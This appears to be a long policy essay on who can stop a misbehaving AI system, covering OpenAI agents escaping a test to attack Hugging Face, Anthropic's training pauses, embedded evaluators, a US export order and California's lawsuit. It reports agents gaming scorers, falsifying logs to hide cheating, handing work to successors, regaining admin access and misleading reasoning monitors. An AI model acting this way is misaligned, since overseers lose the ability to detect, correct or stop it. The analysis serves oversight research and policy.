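OpenAI's new rules depend heavily on monitoring, and therefore on the accuracy of the records that the monitors read. Its agents had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see, but METR found small falsifications in some of the records it was given. According to Nolan, Reuters also reported at least one instance of disconnected monitoring systems. An agent that could reliably deceive or disable the monitors could prevent the alert that is supposed to trigger a pause.

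### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first disclosed on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had slowed its own work several times that year. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had been learning to game its scoring, and restarted from a version saved before the behavior appeared. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Staff found problems in over 10 percent of those tasks, including some that models could pass only by cheating. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, the company paused some of its tests and kept its riskier training tasks on hold for several weeks.

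In mid-August, after those pauses but before the disclosure, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted the contrast between this argument and the pauses. The two are compatible, since Anthropic had paused particular tasks and not a whole model. But some of its training was probably on hold when it made the argument, and outsiders could not have known this.

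The February and April delays are still encouraging, because nobody outside Anthropic was asking for them and the company got no public credit at the time. It also gave up product work. By early April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and stopped developing most new features. However, the evidence for all this comes from Anthropic, which published it when it had good reason to want to look careful.

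Anthropic also missed incidents. According to a letter published by the office of US Representative Casar, one from April went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. In August, it found an earlier case, from January, that it had overlooked. Both developers could have stopped their agents at any time, but for much of the year they did not know they needed to.

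### Why a developer might not stop

OpenAI had commercial reasons not to slow down. Nolan reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that each risked losing customers to the other if it fell behind. OpenAI was also seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, so it had reason to look responsible. Together, these incentives probably favoured short, well-publicised pauses.

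Competition had already weakened a promise by Anthropic, which pledged in 2023 not to train a model unless adequate safety measures were in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, the same month it discarded those three days of training. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. A developer that thinks this way may still take days or weeks to fix a fault in a single model, but it is much less likely to stop for months while its rivals carry on.

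In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board gave way, but pressure from employees now partly favors slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of slowing development, and several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Researchers who can easily find other jobs may be one of the few groups that can make a company lose more by continuing than by stopping.

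The effect of legal risk is harder to predict. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators, insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers to ask whether a company can detect an agent that has escaped. The threat of liability gives developers a reason to stop agents early, but it also makes it risky to keep or publish an internal record of an ignored warning, like the one from June 27. OpenAI published that record, but a company that expected to pay heavily for such an admission might investigate less thoroughly.

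### Depending on the system

A developer can also come to depend on the systems it is supposed to control. Anthropic says that by early April its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its traditional access controls and monitoring were not built for. The company's safeguards include using its own models to probe its closed test environments for weaknesses, and using automated systems to review its training tasks and changes to its infrastructure code.

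Anthropic could still switch Claude off. If one version misbehaved, engineers could go back to an older one and work more slowly. A fault that affected all the recent versions would be much more serious, because Anthropic would lose some of the tools it uses to find weaknesses just when it needed to repair its safeguards. OpenAI may come to depend on models in the same way, since it expects them to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. The research model that it locked away in July was easy to give up because few people used it.

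Developers already rely on AI to find out what their AI has done. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for incidents. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude read those. An earlier AI-run search had missed the set of records that contained the January incident. METR's investigators also had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Some of it went to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. There is no sign that Claude or Sol slanted its findings, but people could check only a small part of them.

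A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it, even if the model doesn't intend this. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and the model kept reasoning that its environment was simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic later gave the record to some of its new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the incident because they also found the reasoning convincing. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Developers are easier to mislead when they judge their systems mainly by their explanations than when they look at what the systems did.

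### Whether punishing a model works

The agents in OpenAI's test expected to fail if the scorer caught them cheating, but this did not make them stop. Many of them looked for ways to alter the record of their actions. At least 20 percent of the agents whose records METR examined showed clear interest in doing this, and about 7 percent of the records contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale. In terms of the deterrence inequality, the agents tried to lower *p*, the chance of discovery, and kept the gain from cheating.

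Some agents had seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next, so they had nothing left to lose. Other agents recruited them for risky experiments for that reason. The prospect of their own run ending did not seem to deter agents much either. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the message board passed its work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget was running out.

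This case does not rule out that some AI systems can be deterred. The agents were worried about a score, and nobody had threatened them with a penalty for attacking Hugging Face. They were also trying to fool an automated scorer, and there was little sign that they wanted to deceive people. But the closest thing to a penalty in this case led them to conceal their behavior, and nothing suggests that a harsher one would have made them obey.

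Retraining does not depend on the model fearing punishment, because low scores in training change how the resulting model behaves. But training reinforces whatever the scorer rewards. OpenAI found that some of its models had earned high scores by cheating during training, and that this became more common as training continued. To test the effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had behaved much less badly before the training.

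Better training seems to reduce harmful behaviour. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training account for much of the improvement, but it found no single cause of the original behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation was simulated, so their behaviour in a real one could be better or worse.

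Retraining can also make misconduct harder to detect. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising misconduct visible in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Anthropic tries to avoid scoring its models' reasoning during training for this reason, but in the spring it discovered that some training runs had done so by accident.

Deleting a model or locking it away stops it from acting, but the model learns nothing from it. Deletion could deter a later model only if that model knew about it, expected the same treatment and wanted to avoid it. Deletion also doesn't remove what the first model left behind. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems.

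## Independent evaluators: METR's access to Anthropic and OpenAI

An independent evaluator cannot switch off a model, fine a company or cancel its contracts. METR read the records of the July attack on Hugging Face and published its findings, but it could not make OpenAI act on them. Evaluators matter because governments, customers and compute providers cannot punish defiance they do not know about. In the deterrence inequality, an evaluator can raise *p*, the chance of discovery and attribution, but others have to impose the penalty.

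Preparing material for an outside evaluator can expose a problem before the evaluator reads any of it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff came across the records of the overlooked January incident while assembling material to share with METR.

Until recently, outside testing often came too late to find anything like this, because evaluators received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also learn little from a finished model about whether the company's monitors cover everything or how its staff respond to an alarm.

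### What the two companies agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers give evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and almost the same internal access as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

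A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and agreed on a separate scope with each. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits on what it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
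| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors missed | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside the company |
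| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that could matter greatly for enforcement. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had overruled a safety team's order to stop a training run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but might not learn that a manager had overruled the safety team.

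Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past training and tests. They can also ask for more access, and they will report publicly what OpenAI granted or refused. But they cannot publish results about internal models, so under these terms Transluce could not have warned the public about the unreleased research model in the July attack.

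In 2023, OpenAI's directors lacked evidence that did not come from management. An independent evaluator could have warned them, and an evaluator's report would give a future board such evidence. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. The unredacted version may be more useful than the public one because the committee can act on details that outsiders will never see.

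OpenAI's arrangement still falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but also welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. The programme improves on the contracts that OpenAI excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those contracts required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything and made the contract terms confidential too, so an evaluator could not easily have told readers how much the company had held back.

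Evaluators get their money from different sources. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for funding evaluators. It has said that pooled or government money would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it probably does not need a fee from any single developer.

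### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in an assessment of its own models published on August 14, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the faults Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such a fault has escaped notice, the report argues, safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the damage.

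METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026. They had started before the new arrangement and did not have employee-like access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

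METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a much weaker endorsement than the word "low" suggests. Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which would remove METR's main reason for reassurance, so METR's agreement about July's models is weak evidence about next year's.

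The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have known this. The examples did not affect the overall verdict, which rested on capability, but they reduced how much anyone should rely on the monitors. Anthropic would need those monitors to catch a more capable model that was defying it.

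METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more evidence, including extensive private data from Anthropic on how much the company's models were speeding up its own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason because the assessment was about that kind of information. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

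So the redactions do not look very narrow, even if each had a good justification. They also suggest that deeper access makes an evaluator better informed but requires everyone else to take more on trust. In October the reviewers saw one document, and Anthropic cut nothing from their review. By November METR had seen much more but could show its readers a smaller share of it.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, and added that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July 15. Crossing such a threshold is supposed to prompt a developer to take further precautions, so a company might be tempted to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. METR could publicly dispute Anthropic's assessment but could not make the company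 treat the threshold as crossed.

The October review appeared 97 days after the date the risk report covered, and by then METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A review that takes this long may still be timely in a dispute with a company, but it is too slow for dealing with an escaped agent.

Evaluators are more useful before an AI system defies its overseers than afterwards. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. If the developers fix them, a misbehaving agent can no longer use them.

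### Publishing compliance records in Costa Rica

An evaluator's report helps to enforce a decision only if publicity changes the behavior of whoever is defying it. Varun Gauri, Jorge Vargas Cullell and Jeffrey Staton tested the effect of publicity in a field study of Costa Rica's constitutional court, which had begun to record whether public agencies carried out its orders. Their results suggest that publishing those records made the agencies obey sooner.

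In the Costa Rican example, the only question was whether the agency had carried out the court's order. Nobody had to judge whether the agency was trustworthy or its services safe. METR's task at Anthropic is much harder, because experts can look at the same evidence about a model and disagree. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" while there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control.

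A developer could already keep a register of every order to pause, restrict or withdraw a model, recording the date of the order, the deadline and the date staff complied. An evaluator with employee-like access could check the entries against internal messages and system logs, and publish the number of late or ignored orders without revealing how the models work. The scopes OpenAI has agreed to so far mostly cover how its models behave, with little on whether its managers obey its safety staff.

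Publicity may be less effective at an AI company than in Costa Rica. The court there issues its orders in public, and the people who won their cases know when an agency has ignored an order. A safety team's orders are often internal, and the team might stop issuing any that would look bad in the register. An agency that is late through neglect also loses little by complying sooner, whereas a developer might have to give up a product launch to comply. Publicity should therefore work best on delays that nobody at the company is very committed to.

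### Whom the evaluators depend on

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to government supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they examine. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks the comparison is badly misleading. Bank examiners work for a public authority that has a legal right to inspect the bank and the power to order changes, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff, or enough independence from the people it is supposed to check.

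The worry that METR is too close to the companies it evaluates has some basis. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of their staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI. In a field this small, an evaluator may be examining a former colleague or a future employer, which can soften their judgement even without a bribe. OpenAI's new rules cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help with the most obvious cases.

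METR also relies on the companies' products. It says that developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and bill for model use, and that it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Six people cannot read a meaningful share of Anthropic's records, so they will need AI systems to search them, as METR's investigators did after the July attack. Even if the developer doesn't interfere with the findings, a model may tend to overlook a certain kind of misconduct, and an evaluator using the same model may overlook it too.

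METR's record is the best reply to the charge of capture. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR also criticised the August report. Anthropic let the October criticism appear when it still had a veto. Either company would also face some public pressure to explain itself if it threw evaluators out, because both made their promises publicly. Similar pressure worked on President Zedillo, who cared about his reputation. This is only partly reassuring, because METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, and nobody knows how either organisation would behave if METR concluded that a very profitable model had to come offline.

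Perez proposes a legal right of access that would let supervising authorities and independent evaluators obtain the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system, even if the developer didn't want them to have it. Such a right would end evaluators' most basic dependence on developers, which is for access, but they would still need someone with the power to act on their findings.

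## National governments: the US order that took two Anthropic models offline

Evaluators can only publish what they find, but a government can issue an order backed by criminal penalties. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about its two newest models, and customers lost access to them within five hours. No AI system had disobeyed anyone, and the people responsible for the models wanted them to stay online. The case is good evidence of how quickly a government can act, but it gives little reason to think that one would act to support somebody else's oversight decision.

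### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked dangerous requests. According to a source close to the company cited in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and officials had not objected.

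On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials after its researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Claude models through its cloud service, so its motive is not obvious. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

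The order required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic could therefore comply only by cutting off everyone, although the order did not itself require a shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which threatened criminal charges for disobedience, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

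On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached. Anthropic had to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases, though it interrupts harmless programming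 work more often than the old one.

### A disputed threat

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

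Anthropic later reported tests that support this. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or someone it approached, but the company says the government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

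A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. The complaint has some merit, because officials could not know on Friday what two weeks of testing would show, and waiting would have been dangerous if the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos could do. But this argument supports the first few days of the 18-day suspension better than it supports the full length.

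Officials learned of the jailbreak from companies and checked very little before acting. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for a newly controlled technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Consulting other agencies might have taken a day or two, but it could have brought in people able to tell a narrow jailbreak from a serious one.

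### What the order could and could not reach

Anthropic had strong reasons to obey, and few threats against a developer could be more effective. Anyone could see whether Fable was still online, so the chance that defiance would be discovered, *p*, was close to 1. The government had just shown that it was willing to act, and Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, risked facing criminal charges and losing a stock market listing.

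The same order would have done much less against an AI system that was defying oversight. It controlled who could use the models but did not stop them from running. An agent that was already working around its instructions on Anthropic's servers could have continued without any foreign national using it. A government also needs to know which company to order to act. For more than a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, even a government with unlimited legal power would not have known this.

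### Licences without a licensing law

On June 2, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press noted that under the final text, this part of the order can't be used to create mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

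Commerce then required Anthropic to get a licence. This did not formally contradict the executive order, which did not change departments' existing powers. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule that lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to firms selling chip technology to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it had never sent one this broad.

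The main legal question is whether someone who types a request to a model on an American server has received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it.

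Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, which is that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign company can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But engineers can also work out a program's source code from the finished software, with difficulty, and the export rules still do not treat showing finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order also covered foreign nationals from every country, whereas the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries.

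Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A government may therefore be able to make a company comply with an order that a court would strike down, because a company losing business every day cannot easily wait for a ruling.

The government may not even need to issue an order. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios, calling the new arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument about the voluntary framework, which officials finished in August.

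The companies at an August 4 White House meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who would count as a trusted partner. Secrecy may be reasonable for the hacking tests, since publishing them could help attackers, but it is harder to justify for the rest of the framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat all developers alike, and safety teams cannot hold their managers to rules they have not seen.

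### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (2026) would create a more specific power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It would require large developers to be able to stop their models and cut off users, and would let the government order them to do so after certain incidents.

| | June 2026 directive | Proposed AI Kill Switch Act |
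|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage |
| What the company must do | Get a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Whatever the Secretary orders in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown |
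| Ways to object | None set out in advance | Reconsideration by the Secretary within five days, and a federal appeals court |
| Penalty | Possible criminal charges | Up to $20 million a day |

Most of these triggers concern a system that has escaped human control, so the bill comes much closer to enforcing oversight than the June directive did. The Amazon jailbreak would probably not have qualified. The sabotage wording does not specify who must commit it, so it might also cover a manager who blocks a shutdown ordered by the company's safety staff. That would depend on whether an internal instruction counts as "lawful", which the bill does not define.

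Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered much of that attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped, though a court could decide that the exception ended once they reached the internet. The bill also applies to technology that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the attack. The published draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain the mismatch.

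The fines may not be large enough either. A full year of disobeying an emergency order would cost at most $7.3 billion, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's valuation in May. The bill also lets the Attorney General go to court, and a judge's order would probably worry executives more than the fine.

If the system is resisting, a government order may only duplicate its overseers' instructions, and the developer still has to find a way to stop it. The requirement to maintain a working shutdown method beforehand could therefore matter more than the emergency power, provided somebody tests the method. The bill provides for audits after an emergency order but does not clearly require a shutdown drill before one.

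### When the government punished a limit on AI

Earlier in 2026, the government had used its power against restrictions Anthropic wanted to keep on the use of its models. The Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to accept use of their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic would not sign without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the military from using its models and defence contractors from using them for government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court, and the case was still open in June.

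One respectable argument for the department's position is that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. But that is a reason to buy from another supplier. It doesn't explain why contractors should stop using Claude too, which looks more like a penalty. The people responsible for Claude had decided to restrict it, and the government tried to make that decision expensive for them.

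This history makes the June order harder to interpret. Senior administration figures had publicly attacked Anthropic, including David Sacks, who had called it "woke". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, told his followers he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Other evidence counts against revenge as the motive. Amazon raised the alarm, officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions on its own model. Anthropic itself had said that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Hostility may have made the government quicker to compel Anthropic, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the order.

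Whatever the motive, the settlement gave the government more leverage. The Commerce Department can restore the controls if "circumstances change", a condition so vague that the threat of restoring them could affect an unrelated dispute about weapons. President Putin's law on obeying Russia's Constitutional Court had a similar weakness, since its penalties fell only on his opponents.

### Customer and promoter

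The US government also wants the AI industry to succeed. Executive Order 14409 opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and aims to deploy the best technology rapidly. Officials have become more cautious, and in May they signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But an administration that sees AI as a race with China would find it hard to keep a leading American model offline for long.

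The government is also a customer, which adds to the difficulty. Federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June, partly because the model helps defend computer networks. The more an agency relies on a model for this, the more a shutdown would hurt the government. Government testers may also come to depend on developers. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised them early access, technical staff and a "significant" amount of computing power. This support should improve the tests, but it may also let the developer influence what gets tested.

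Other national governments have less power over American developers. Some European lawmakers called the US order a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. The EU can restrict a model in its own market, but it cannot easily stop one running on servers in the United States.

### The case for a strong executive power

Even so, a government has powers that the other candidates lack. The Commerce Department took less than a day to make a developer withdraw a model it wanted to keep selling, while OpenAI's directors could not keep their chosen chief executive in place for a week. A government can also give every developer the same order, so that none falls behind its competitors by stopping alone.

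In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A fast process could meet most of these standards. The law could let officials suspend a model for a few days on limited evidence, but require them to publish their reasons and persuade a judge before extending the suspension. That would have allowed the first weekend of the Fable shutdown but made the following two weeks harder to justify.

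It is harder to ensure by law that a government is willing to act for other overseers. Under the proposed Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order after an incident but is not required to. The company must report an incident within 15 days, but a safety team whose shutdown instruction was ignored would have no right to demand a decision. Giving such a team or an evaluator the right to a prompt answer with written reasons would at least make it harder for officials to do nothing when the developer is an important supplier.

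## Regulators: California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in a single afternoon. Regulators that work through investigations, lawsuits and fines are much slower, but they have to state their case and the company can answer it. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to have AI models taken off the EU market, but by early December it had not opened a formal investigation into the attack.

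### The case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI's business and the nonprofit foundation that governs it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that were not written for AI. One lets the state act against a public nuisance, an activity that endangers the community, such as polluting a river. The other, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

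The nuisance claim is that OpenAI's experiments put anyone with a connected computer at risk, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them. The deception claim is that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were already out.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. This is the closest the state comes to enforcing someone else's oversight decision, since OpenAI's management had adopted the rule and Bonta wants a court to penalise the company for not following it. But if companies can be punished for breaking their own safety rules, they have a reason to write weaker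 ones.

Bonta does not need to show why the agents attacked Hugging Face. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he told reporters, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). On this view, the developer is responsible for whatever its system does, so a regulator can threaten the developer even if the system itself cannot be deterred.

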